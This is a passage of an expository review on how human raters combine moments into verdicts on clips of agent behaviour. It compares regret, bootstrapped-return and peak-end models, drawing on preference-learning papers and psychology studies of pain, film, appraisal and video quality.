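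Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separates what the rater wants from what they believe, if two axioms hold. First, a reward function must be able to represent the rater's preferences between complete futures. Second, the rater must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined futures may be wrong, but they must all come from one fixed belief about how the agent behaves and how the world responds. Under that belief, the state at the end of a clip must not affect how often the agent visits each state in the long run. A rater who believes that a fatal crash changes everything afterwards may not meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't directly cover some of the worst accidents. It could still cover a crash that counts as a one-off loss, if all runs end in the same final state.

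They also tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated raters who both wanted the robot in the top right corner. One understood the grid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The raters gave different verdicts, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce its typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was slower when the raters' estimates of the future were larger. It was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because the estimates then cancelled out.

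These results depend on the rater judging by bootstrapped return. Learning still works if the rater only adds up the reward at each moment, because the learner can set its estimate of the future to zero everywhere. But Marklund and Van Roy conclude that learning with bootstrapped return also isn't guaranteed to recover the right reward if the rater judges by regret and has mistaken beliefs.

The model also assumes that raters estimate what will happen after the clip from its last state alone. Someone who has just watched a driver brush past a pedestrian may expect worse driving for the rest of the trip, even if the clip ends on an empty road. The model cannot represent this lower opinion of the driver, and would presumably count its effect on the rater's judgement as part of the penalty for passing so close.

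### Judging what the same agent would do next

In Assmus and colleagues' model, the rater adds up the scores in a segment and then estimates how the agent on screen would carry on. The clip itself gives the rater some idea of what this agent would do, which is easier to estimate than what a perfect agent would do. The model discounts later steps and allows the estimate to be wrong by up to a fixed amount.

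Longer segments reduce the harm from errors in the rater's estimates. With a discount of 0.99 per step, an error counts for 96% of its size at the end of a five-step segment and 61% at the end of a 50-step one. But longer segments also mean fewer verdicts for the same viewing time, and Assmus and colleagues' limit on the resulting random error grows with the square root of segment length. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the amount of behaviour the rater could watch, as this analysis predicts.

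Their algorithm, SP3O, uses verdicts on segments to train a policy directly, without learning a reward first. They compared it with three methods that use verdicts on whole runs, on three simulated robot tasks. When runs were longest, SP3O beat all three methods on every task with at least one of the segment lengths tried. They also trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using comparisons of single sentences. When each text was 64 tokens (word fragments) long, SP3O did better than one existing method and about as well as another. With longer texts, it reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while both other methods slowed down.

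Software, not people, produced all of these verdicts. In the robot tasks, the simulated rater used the actual score from a later stretch of the same run as its estimate of what would follow. In the language task, a toxicity classifier scored each sentence without estimating what would follow. The experiments suggest that comparing short segments is efficient, but they don't test whether people imagine how the agent would continue after a segment ends.

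*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* argues that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with alternatives. Its method, RePO, defines regret as the value of the best policy minus the value of taking the observed step and then continuing as the model that wrote the text would. If a novice chess player finds a brilliant sacrifice but can't follow it up, the move has no regret under Knox's definition but a lot under RePO's. RePO builds on policy-labelled preference learning, a 2025 method from Cho and colleagues that records which policy produced each piece of behaviour. Without that record, a learner may confuse the effects of a poor policy with those of an unpredictable environment.

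The researchers compared RePO with several other ways of training language models on preferences. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers without a separate reward model. Another, KTO, uses Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. The table gives percentages for a model with four billion parameters. The first two tests measure how often language-model judges preferred its answers, and the other two measure how often it answered mathematics problems correctly.

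| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |

RePO clearly beats DPO, but KTO, which does not use regret, beats RePO on three of the four tests. With a smaller model, RePO narrowly beats KTO on three of the four.

In another experiment, the researchers cut off the ends of correct solutions and added comparisons that marked the shortened versions as worse. This raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6 to 77.7 with the smaller model, while RePO's stayed at about 80. They conclude that RePO already treats unfinished work as worse, whereas DPO has to learn this from data. But DPO scored 77.3 with the same model in their main comparison, without the extra data, so the improvement may largely reflect a weak baseline.

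RePO's success in mathematics is also probably weak evidence about how people judge. The training data paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, labelled by an answer check instead of a human rater. Both solutions start from the same question and run to the end, and adding a given word to a text has only one possible result, so partial return and Knox's version of regret must rank them the same way. A simpler version of RePO that didn't use information about which model had written each solution performed about as well, so the gains over DPO may come from how the method spreads credit over the steps of a solution.

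## The view that raters remember the most intense moment and the end

Partial return and regret both rank Drives 1 and 2 equal, ahead of Drive 3. The peak-end rule, which is based mainly on the most intense moment and the last one, ranks Drive 3 first and Drive 2 last. The evidence for this rule comes mostly from people judging their own pain and pleasure, which may differ from judging how a machine drives.

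### The rule as a formula

If w is the weight a rater gives to the peak, somewhere between 0 and 1, then

segment score = w × (score of the peak) + (1 − w) × (score of the last moment).

The classic studies give the two moments equal weight, so w is one half.

| | Peak | End | Peak-end score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | −4 | +1 | −1.5 | 5 |
| Drive 2 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 5 |
| Drive 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

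The psychologists who developed the rule did not use the logistic formula. Applied to these scores, the formula gives an 82% chance that a rater will prefer Drive 3 to Drive 1, and a 92% chance that they will prefer Drive 1 to Drive 2. With sums instead of these scores, the chances are 0.7% and 50%.

The order doesn't depend much on the weights. Drive 2 scores −4 with any weights because its peak and its end are the same step. Drive 1 scores 1 − 5w, which is below zero when the peak's weight, w, is more than a fifth.

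The length of the drive has no effect on the score. If Drive 1 lasted a hundred steps with only one brush with a pedestrian, it would still score −1.5. Good driving therefore can't offset a brief danger, as it can under the other two models. But repeated danger doesn't lower the score further. A second, equally bad brush at step 7 would lower the sum from 5 to 0 but leave the peak-end score unchanged.

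### Which moment is the peak

"Most intense" could mean furthest from neutral in either direction. Suppose that at step 8 of Drive 1 the driver makes way for an ambulance, and the rater scores this at +5. The peak is then +5, the drive scores 3, and the brush with the pedestrian no longer affects the score. If the peak means the worst moment, the score is still −1.5. A third definition averages the best, worst and last moments, which gives 0.67. Depending on the definition, this drive scores higher or lower than the uneventful Drive 3.

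The early experiments don't settle how the rule applies to mixed episodes, because they used episodes that were good throughout or bad throughout. For *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (1993), Fredrickson and Kahneman chose film clips that test viewers had all rated as positive or all rated as negative. They also showed two clips that produced varied or mixed feelings, but left them out of the results. Fredrickson and Kahneman write that the rule has worked for emotionally uniform episodes. A pleasant drive with one frightening second is not uniform, so anyone who applies the rule to safety and takes the peak to be the worst moment is adding an assumption.

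The end is easier to identify, but researchers still have to decide how much of the episode to count. Fredrickson and Kahneman averaged the last ten seconds of each film, while studies of medical procedures used the last few minutes. If the end of a drive means its last three steps, Drive 2 scores −2.3 instead of −4.

The end may also count for more when people believe the episode is over. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, people talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Those who thought they had finished judged the relationship largely by how they had felt during the final conversation, while those who expected to continue another day showed no such pattern. Someone who rates a two-second clip from the middle of a run may know that the run continues, so the last frame might count for less than the formula implies.

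### The film clips

Fredrickson and Kahneman showed twelve plotless films to 32 students at Berkeley. Six of the films were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as one of an amputation. Each film had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length. Every student saw half of the films in the short version and the other half in the long version. While watching, they moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film they marked their overall pleasure or discomfort on a 100-millimetre line.

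The table gives the average correlation between a student's overall ratings and several other measures. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Measure | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak plus end | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Duration | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Duration, allowing for peak and end | 0.06 | −0.02 |

Students did rate the long unpleasant films as worse than the short ones, at 65 millimetres of discomfort against 55. But their feelings at each moment also grew worse as the long films went on, and the last row suggests that this accounts for the whole difference. Fredrickson and Kahneman use the term duration neglect for this pattern, in which length has little or no effect of its own on the later judgement. They advise caution about the near-zero figures, partly because each student's correlations were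 calculated from only six films.

Two of the pleasant films give more direct evidence against the view that people add up how they felt at each moment. Students rated the long versions of the puppy and waves films slightly lower than the short ones, even though on average they still felt good throughout the waves film and until almost the end of the puppy film.

These results support the peak more strongly than the end. For the unpleasant films, the end added almost nothing once the peak was known, and the peak alone predicted ratings better than the two together. This is partly because discomfort kept rising, so the worst moment tended to come late and the two measures were highly correlated (0.91). The end made a separate contribution only for the pleasant films.

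In a second study, 96 other students ranked the films after seeing all of them. Half knew in advance that they would rank the films, and the other half had to do it from memory. For unpleasant films, duration correlated with the rankings at 0.24 in the first group and 0.12 in the second, although the difference was only marginally significant. People who rate clips for a learning program know beforehand that they will judge them, so they are more like the first group and may neglect duration a little less.

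### The cold water

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) put 32 male students through two trials. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant but less painful. Half did the short trial first, and half did the long one first. The students expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

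The students chose the long trial by 22 to 10. On a discomfort scale from 0 to 14, their average rating after 60 seconds was about 8.4 in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, chose the short trial by 6 to 5. The peak-end rule predicts this near-even split, because the two trials had about the same peak and the same end for these students. In a repeat of the experiment without the discomfort meter, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the preference doesn't depend on people reporting their pain during the trial.

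Most of the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this had little to do with their choice. On average, they remembered the long trial as causing less discomfort overall. One student, comparing the two durations afterwards, muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

The result is hard to reconcile with the view that people add up the pain of each moment, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more. It is weaker evidence that people rely on the peak and the end in particular. For simplicity, we can assume that discomfort stayed at 8.4 for the first minute and then fell steadily.

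| Rule | Short trial | Long trial | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over seconds | 504 | 716 | Short |
| Average | 8.4 | 8.0 | Long |
| Peak and end, equally weighted | 8.4 | 7.1 | Long |

Someone who judged by the average of all the moments would also have chosen the long trial. (If discomfort built up slowly during the first minute, the averages could be closer or even reversed.)

### The colonoscopies

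Redelmeier and Kahneman studied patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible tube through the bowel. This can be very painful. As Fredrickson and Kahneman describe the study, 101 patients rated their discomfort every minute during procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. They judged the whole experience straight afterwards and again a month later. Their discomfort at the worst moment and over the last few minutes, weighted equally, predicted these judgements well, but the length of the procedure was not a significant predictor.

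These were only records of what happened to each patient, so they can't show that a gentler ending causes a better memory. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this with a randomised trial of 682 patients. For 337 patients, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which is much less painful than the rest of the procedure. The patients did not know which group they were in, and the staff did not open the envelope with the instructions until the final stage.

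| | Standard procedure | Gentler ending |
|---|---|---|
| Peak pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Duration in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Overall discomfort, judged afterwards (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in overall discomfort was statistically significant. The difference in return rates became significant only after the researchers adjusted for each patient's history, reason for the procedure and findings. With that adjustment, the odds of returning were 41% higher, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%.

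Total pain was about the same in both groups of patients, whereas the students with their hands in cold water chose more pain over less. The second group's procedures lasted less than a minute longer on average, and multiplying average pain by duration gives about 97 for that group and 99 for the other. The trial is more useful for separating the effect of the ending from the effect of average pain. Average pain differed by only 0.2 points between the groups. Judging by how closely average pain tracked patients' ratings, that would explain a difference of about 0.15 in overall discomfort, but the actual difference was 0.5. The margin of error is about 0.4 either way, so the trial suggests, but doesn't quite prove, that the ending has an influence of its own.

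The correlations within the trial are less favourable to the rule. Average pain was the best single predictor of overall discomfort, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.44 for peak pain, 0.33 for pain in the last three minutes, 0.32 for pain in the first three minutes, and 0.10 for duration. Even if peak and final pain had been unrelated to each other, the best weighted combination of the two would have had a correlation of only about 0.55 with overall discomfort. It would have been lower if patients with higher peak pain also tended to have more pain at the end, which seems likely.

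### A few moments that stand for the whole

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain their findings with a remark by the novelist Milan Kundera, that memory takes photographs and does not make films. Photographs, unlike a film, don't preserve how long each part lasted. On this view, a person asked for an overall judgement recalls a few representative moments and takes a weighted average of the feelings attached to them, so a longer episode doesn't get a larger total. Adding a mildly bad stretch can even improve the judgement, if one of the representative moments comes from that stretch and is less bad than the others.

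Kahneman and colleagues compare this to vision, which seems to represent objects by their edges and other special points. People may likewise represent a long experience by its transitions and extremes. Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory* that the brain needs such shortcuts because accounting for every moment would require too much computation.

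This view attributes the neglect of duration more to inattention than to forgetting. Students in the film study could tell the long films from the short ones, and most participants in the cold-water study could tell which trial was longer, but they didn't use that information. Fredrickson and Kahneman therefore suppose that people might stop neglecting duration if something drew their attention to time.

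Features other than the peak and the end can also shape how people judge an experience. Both 1993 papers mention evidence that people respond to how fast things are getting better or worse, and the cold-water paper suggests that first impressions sometimes dominate. A peak can also lose its importance afterwards. In an experiment with simulated queues by Ziv Carmon and Kahneman, people who joined an unusually short queue felt good for quite a while, even when it moved slowly. Eventually they gave up hope of a short wait and their mood dropped sharply. Their later judgements reflected only the disappointment. If raters of driving behave similarly, an impressive overtaking manoeuvre may add nothing to their judgement once it has led to a collision.

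### The average predicts about as well

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from the research that followed. It found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later judgement of it. This is strong by the standards of psychology, though it leaves about two-thirds of the variation in judgements unexplained. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-analysis of the Peak-End Rule and its Boundary Conditions* (Alaybek, 2020), used 85 studies that reported an effect of the peak and 95 that reported an effect of the end. It found a correlation of 0.57, and the effect held for most kinds of people and methods.

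Alaybek and colleagues also compared the peak and end with other features of an experience. The first moment, the least intense moment (the trough), the trend and the amount of variation had weaker effects, and duration had essentially none. But the average over the whole experience predicted judgements about as well as the peak and end did.

This last result matters for learning from raters because the average and the peak-end rule can rank the same drives differently by danger. Both ignore duration, so duration neglect can't show which one people use. The average moment score is 0.5 for Drive 1, 0.5 for Drive 2 and 0 for Drive 3, which is the same order that the sums give. When segments are equally long, the average is the sum divided by the same number of steps, so the two always give the same ranking. A program that assumes people add will therefore rank equal-length clips correctly if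 people average, but it will get the three drives wrong if they go by the peak and the end.

The peak-end rule and the average predict judgements about equally well partly because their predictions seldom differ. A procedure that is painful on average usually also has a painful worst moment and a fairly painful end. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) report in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* that in earlier studies of mood in daily life, average mood correlated at 0.79 to 0.84 with the peak and at 0.60 to 0.69 with the end. If someone in those studies had always judged by the exact average, their judgements would have correlated at about 0.8 with the peak, and a researcher who looked only at peaks and ends would have found strong support for the peak-end rule.

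The film study has this weakness too. Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated each student's average feeling during a film, but set it aside because it added no new information, and treated the peak and end as the more efficient measures. They had picked films whose content barely changed, so the three measures were unlikely to differ much. They can differ much more for a drive with a single dangerous second.

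### How to tell the rules apart

One way to test this view is to check whether adding the peak and the end to the average better predicts people's overall judgements. Several studies found that neither moment had an effect after allowing for the average, but most had fewer than 80 participants and could easily have missed a small effect. Scharbert and colleagues later had 1,889 people report their mood four or five times a day for four weeks and then judge their overall well-being. The peak and the end did have a disproportionate influence on these judgements. The size of the influence depended on the wording of the question and on how much time counted as a peak or an end. The most extreme week had a stronger influence than the most extreme moment, but a week is a quarter of the whole period, so this result is only loosely comparable to one bad second in a drive.

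Another approach is to reorder the same moments, which changes the end but keeps the sum, the average and the peak fixed, as with Drives 1 and 2. Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, made a comparison like this with gifts of candy. They followed up a small 2008 study by Do, Rupert and Wolford, in which children who got a chocolate bar and then bubblegum were less satisfied than children who got only the chocolate. Mah and Bernstein ran three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the first, 560 people rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale of smiling faces.

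| Gift | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Chocolate bar | 5.72 |
| Lollipop | 4.53 |
| Chocolate bar, then lollipop | 5.76 |
| Lollipop, then chocolate bar | 5.59 |

If the peak and the end have equal weight, the peak-end rule predicts a rating of about 5.1 for the chocolate bar followed by the lollipop, and about 5.7 for the reverse order. The order made no significant difference, and the small difference observed was in the opposite direction. Averaging the two gifts predicts about 5.1 for either order, which is also too low. Adding them predicts that two gifts will please people more than one. They didn't, although many people may already have been near the top of the scale. The results best fit the idea that people judged by the better gift alone. Mah and Bernstein calculate that the data favour no peak-end effect over a peak-end effect by about 12 to 1, and the other two experiments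 didn't find one either.

Two small gifts are a poor model of a long episode, though. Nobody ate the candy during the experiment, and people gave their ratings immediately, so they had little to remember. The result still shows that a pleasant or disappointing ending doesn't always change people's overall judgement, so the rule isn't universal.

Testing the weight of the peak requires two segments with the same average and the same ending, one with its bad moments concentrated and the other with them spread out. Reordering the moments or making the ending gentler does not test this. A suitable comparison for Drive 1 would be a Drive 4 that alternates between 0 and +1 and finishes on +1. Like Drive 1, it totals 5, averages 0.5 and ends well, but nothing in it is worse than neutral. Its peak-end score is 1, against −1.5 for Drive 1, so a rater who follows the peak-end rule should prefer Drive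 4 about 92% of the time, while one who adds or averages should have no preference. The film, cold-water and colonoscopy studies do not make this comparison, although the weight people give to a single bad moment matters most for judging a brief danger.

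## Whether findings about one's own pain hold for watching someone else act

The patients and students in the pain experiments judged their own sensations from memory. Someone who rates a robot or a self-driving car feels no pain and can often replay the clip before answering. Either difference could make the worst moment and the end influence the rating less. Psychologists and television engineers have studied tasks closer to the rater's, including appraising employees and grading video with brief faults.

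### Other people's discomfort

The first evidence for the peak-end rule came from people judging other people's experiences. In 1992 Varey and Kahneman gave participants lists of discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that hypothetical people had reported every five minutes during experiences such as sitting in a vibrating room or listening to drilling. Participants rated the series 2, 5, 8, 4 as less bad overall than 2, 5, 8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The peak-end rule predicts this (6 versus 8), but so does a plain average (4.75 versus 5). The length of an episode explained only 3% of the variation in judgements.

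The whole list was on the page, so nobody had to remember anything. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the list format itself led people to neglect duration, since people find it easier to average a column of numbers than to add it up. They asked 113 students to rate 36 such episodes from 0 to 100. One group saw plain lists, and another saw bar charts that always had room for ten bars, so a longer episode filled more of the chart. A third group saw lists with empty boxes for the unused intervals, which reminded them how long an episode could be.

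In the two groups with lists, the average rating rose only from 45 for 15-minute episodes to 48 for 35-minute ones. In the group with charts, the published averages imply a rise from about 42 to about 54. Strict adding would have raised ratings from 15 to 35, so even students with charts didn't fully count length. Liersch and McKenzie then worked out which rule best explained each student's ratings.

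| Display | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with empty boxes | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Bar chart | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Liersch and McKenzie think the difference between the two lists was probably random variation, but with 37 and 38 students in the groups, chance alone would produce such a wide gap in the peak-end column less than once in a thousand times. The empty boxes didn't make students much more sensitive to length, yet they apparently tripled the share who judged by the peak and the end. If such a small change in layout can do this, people probably don't have one fixed rule for combining moments.

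The study also shows how pooled data can mislead. For the plain list, the group's average ratings correlated at 0.87 with the averaging rule and 0.84 with the peak-end rule, although three times as many students used the averaging rule as the peak-end rule. Without the 19% who used the peak-end rule, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.63. A single preference model fitted to the pooled verdicts of many raters could mislead in the same way.

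In a second experiment, with 120 students, some charts ended where the episode ended, so short and long episodes filled their charts equally. The share of students who appeared to add fell from 33% with the original charts to 13% with the shortened ones. Liersch and McKenzie conclude that students had been estimating how full the chart looked, not adding numbers.

Neither result transfers directly, because a clip has no column of numbers to average and no chart to fill. *Duration sensitivity depends on stimulus familiarity* (2009) proposes that people ignore duration when they judge something in isolation because they have nothing to compare it with. On that view, raters should be more sensitive to length when they compare two clips than when they grade one. But Varey and Kahneman's participants had 24 episodes of different lengths to compare and still mostly ignored length.

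### Employees whose results rise and fall

A manager's appraisal is closer to rating an agent, because it concerns how well someone performed and not how they felt. In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance* (Reb and Cropanzano, 2007), 64 business students played regional supervisors and rated hypothetical salespeople's past six months from −100 to +100. Each salesperson's record showed 26 weekly figures for revenue above or below the company's long-term average, either in a table or on a graph. The researchers varied these figures' average, trend and week-to-week scatter independently.

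Average weekly sales affected the ratings most. Salespeople who averaged $1,800 a week below the norm got a mean rating of −52, and those who averaged $1,800 above it got +59. But the order of the weeks also made a large difference to the ratings of people with the same total sales.

| Pattern over 26 weeks | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 25 |
| Fall, then recovery | 12 |
| Flat | 2 |
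| Rise, then fall | −1 |
| Steady decline | −17 |

Adding and averaging both predict the same rating for all five patterns. The peak-end rule does only somewhat better. It predicts similar ratings for steady improvers and those who recovered, because both finished about $1,800 above their own average and their best and worst weeks were about equally extreme, but their ratings differ by 13 points. A weighted average that gives earlier weeks less weight would put all five patterns in the right order. It would also predict a lower rating for a rise and fall than for flat results, but the difference between those two ratings was not statistically significant. Reb and Cropanzano suggest that the high peak in the middle may have made up for the poor finish.

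The display format mattered here too. The gap between the weakest and strongest salespeople was 146 points when students saw tables and 77 when they saw graphs, but the gap between steady improvement and steady decline was larger with graphs (51 points) than with tables (33).

One explanation for the effect of trend is that people extrapolate it. Ferris, Reb and colleagues (2018), in *What Goes Up Must… Keep Going Up?*, repeated the task and also asked raters how confident they were, on a five-point scale, that each employee would do well in future. Among 76 students in Singapore, confidence was 1.1 to 1.5 points higher for improving employees than for declining ones. In the researchers' model, these expectations account for about 9 to 12 points of the difference in ratings of past performance. The lower figure in each range is for students who had first done an exercise on how several events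 in their lives were connected, meant to encourage more holistic thinking. In a second study, with 373 employees in the United States and China, the trend changed American raters' expectations by 2.0 points and Chinese raters' by 1.6.

This resembles bootstrapped return, in which the rater adds an estimate of what will follow, except that these raters were told to judge only the past. The evidence for extrapolation is indirect because Ferris and colleagues measured expectations without manipulating them, and they acknowledge that ratings of the past probably also shape expectations.

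If raters are extrapolating, they might rank Drive 2 below Drive 1 because a driver whose run ends in a brush with a pedestrian seems likely to have another. The peak-end rule predicts the same ranking for a different reason. Telling raters that the run is over and the driver will never drive again could separate the two explanations, since extrapolation should then matter less. But in Fredrickson's experiment with new acquaintances, the final conversation mattered more to people who thought they had finished.

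Appraisal studies offer less evidence about a single very bad performance. Reb and Cropanzano found that how much performance varied from week to week made no difference, but the variation was modest, and they didn't include anyone with one terrible week. They suggest that a single extremely bad performance might have an unduly strong effect, and leave the question to future research. Ferris and colleagues cite Lee and Dalal (2011) to suggest that ratings may depend on an employee's best or worst results as well as the average.

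Watching a performance can also produce different results from reading about one. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance*, 183 people watched a videotape of an average lecture, followed by either two good lectures or two poor ones. When there was a delay before the rating, ratings of the first lecture shifted towards the quality of the later ones. Ultimate frisbee players, however, gave more weight to early attempts when they watched footage of someone catching and throwing and judged that person's ability once at the end. They may have made up their minds early about the player's skill, and someone rating a robot could do the same.

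### Video with brief faults

Digital television pictures sometimes break up for a few seconds, and broadcasters want to know how much this spoils a programme. In the laboratory, people watch a recording with a brief fault in it and then give one rating for the whole. Of the laboratory tasks here, this is the closest to judging a long clip that contains a short failure.

Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, report five experiments. Viewers rated a 30-second sequence lower when the worst picture quality came at the end than when it came at the beginning. The length of a fault had little effect on ratings, and the best predictor was how bad the fault was at its worst. In other tests with 30-second sequences, ratings differed by about half a point on a five-point scale depending on whether the same fault came in the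 first or last ten seconds.

The finding about length is more informative than the duration neglect in the pain studies, which couldn't separate the peak-end rule from the average. In the television experiments, the fault got longer while the sequence stayed the same length, which lowered the average quality but made the worst moment no worse. A viewer who added or averaged would count a six-second fault three times as heavily as an equally bad two-second one, but Hands and Avons' viewers apparently didn't give longer faults this extra weight.

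The effect of position disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously as they watched. That may partly explain why the end added so little for unpleasant films in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study, where students used a knob to give ratings throughout. It can't be the full explanation, because people in the cold-water experiments preferred the gentler ending whether or not they had used a discomfort meter.

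Engineers have also tried to calculate overall ratings from moment-by-moment ones. Hamberg and de Ridder, in *Time-varying Image Quality*, had people rate a three-minute video continuously and give overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. The main parts of their model are a weight and a non-linear average. The weight shrinks exponentially the further back a moment lies, so recent material affects the overall rating more. The non-linear average can make one large fault count for more than several small ones with the same total.

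A simple average of this kind raises the size of each fault to a power p, averages the results, and then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p grows, it approaches the size of the worst fault. The table leaves out the effect of position, and the brush with the pedestrian counts as a fault of size 4.

| Faults in the drive | p = 1 | p = 4 | Worst fault only |
|---|---|---|---|
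| One of size 4 in ten steps | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Ten of size 0.4 in ten steps | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| One of size 4 in a hundred steps | 0.04 | 1.3 | 4 |

With p at 4, making the drive ten times longer reduces the effect of the brush by less than half, whereas the ordinary average reduces it by nine-tenths. A learning program could therefore estimate p from the verdicts instead of assuming that raters either average everything or look only at the worst moment. It would need varied examples, including some with concentrated faults and some with faults spread thinly.

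Judgements of sound show similar effects. In *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001), listeners took about 10 seconds to react to a large, sudden drop in quality but about 30 seconds to react to a large improvement. Problems near the end also affected overall ratings differently from earlier problems. The slow recovery may partly explain this, since a late fault leaves no time for the listener's opinion to improve. If raters of driving react in the same way, a moment score may partly reflect earlier moments. Someone who scores Drive 1 continuously may still be marking the driver down several steps after the brush, when the driving is good again.

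These experiments are good evidence about how people combine moments of varying quality in a recording. But the faults were in the picture, and viewers have no reason to ask whether anyone could have avoided those, as they might with dangerous driving. The experiments therefore can't test the regret model's prediction that a rater would excuse a driver who had no better option.

### Why the end counts

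More recent experiments suggest that the end matters partly because people remember it better, even when they judge a sequence immediately. *All's eco‐friendly that ends eco‐friendly* (Sörqvist, 2024) reports three experiments in which people estimated the total carbon footprint of a series of items. The last items influenced the estimates more than the first ones. A group of low-carbon items shown together also had a relatively large effect when it stood out from the rest.

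The follow-up *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)* (Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues, 2025) began with 32 people who made mock shopping trips of three, five or seven choices. Each choice was between two foods with the same environmental label, so the shopper couldn't change how green the trip was. Shoppers rated a trip as less environmentally friendly when the food with the worst label came last than when it came first. The effect was just as large when they did arithmetic between choices.

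Later the researchers gave people another task between the last item and the judgement. People then no longer remembered the last items as much better than the others, and those items influenced the rating less. Sörqvist and colleagues take this as support for a memory explanation. The labels caused no pain, so the extra weight on the end doesn't seem to depend on strong feelings. If memory is the cause, replaying the earlier parts of a clip should reduce the weight a rater gives to the end, while replaying only the last few seconds could increase it.

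### Good and bad moments in daily life

Scharbert and colleagues studied ordinary days, which mix good and bad moments as most drives do. The influence of the peak and the end depended partly on whether they asked about well-being in general or something more specific. Raters might likewise give a dangerous moment different weight when asked "Which drive was better?" than when asked "Which driver was more careful?", although Scharbert and colleagues didn't test such questions.

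In mixed episodes, it is also unclear which moment counts as the peak. In the version of Drive 1 with the ambulance, the most intense moment is the driver's good deed, but raters may not treat it as the peak. People pay more attention to bad events than to good ones and remember them better, so the worst moment should influence a later judgement more than the best. The end should matter more when people judge good feelings than bad ones, because they remember less of the earlier good moments. In a 2009 study of mixed experiences, Miron-Shatz found that people's overall judgements were related to their lowest point but not to their highest or last.

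That result concerns people's own feelings, but it agrees with the television experiments on the importance of the worst moment. For safety, the worst moment is therefore a better guess at the peak than the most intense moment, good or bad. A good deed may still make the judgement less harsh, since the salespeople whose performance rose and then fell seem to have got some credit for their best weeks.

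### What to expect from someone rating a clip

The extra weight on the worst moment is the part of the peak-end rule most likely to apply to people rating agents. It appears in judgements of recorded video, where viewers feel no pain, and the fault-length result is hard to explain if people simply add up or average the moments they see. The size of that extra weight is less clear. In the study of written discomfort ratings, 19% to 58% of people relied on the peak and the end, depending on the layout.

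The end probably matters most when someone watches a long run once and rates it immediately. A shift of half a point on a five-point scale is enough to change many close comparisons, but it may be too small to reverse a clear one. Continuous scoring should reduce the effect. A filled delay may also reduce it, though the lecture experiment suggests that a delay can distort ratings in other ways. The effect should be small in the one- or two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues used, because raters still remember the beginning clearly when the clip ends.

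When two clips are equally long, as they often are in preference data, it doesn't matter if raters neglect total length, but it still matters if they neglect how long the danger lasts. A rater may judge a car that drives on the wrong side of the road for six seconds about as harshly as one that does so for two, even though the first car was exposed to oncoming traffic for three times as long.

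## Which model fits people who compare the behaviour of artificial agents

Nobody can observe the scores a rater gives each moment, so it is hard to tell which rule the rater used to turn them into a verdict. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a game, teaching people what everything in it was worth, and asking them to compare short clips of a delivery van. The researchers knew the scores, so they could work out how a rater who adds them up, or one who judges by regret, would answer each question.

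### The delivery game

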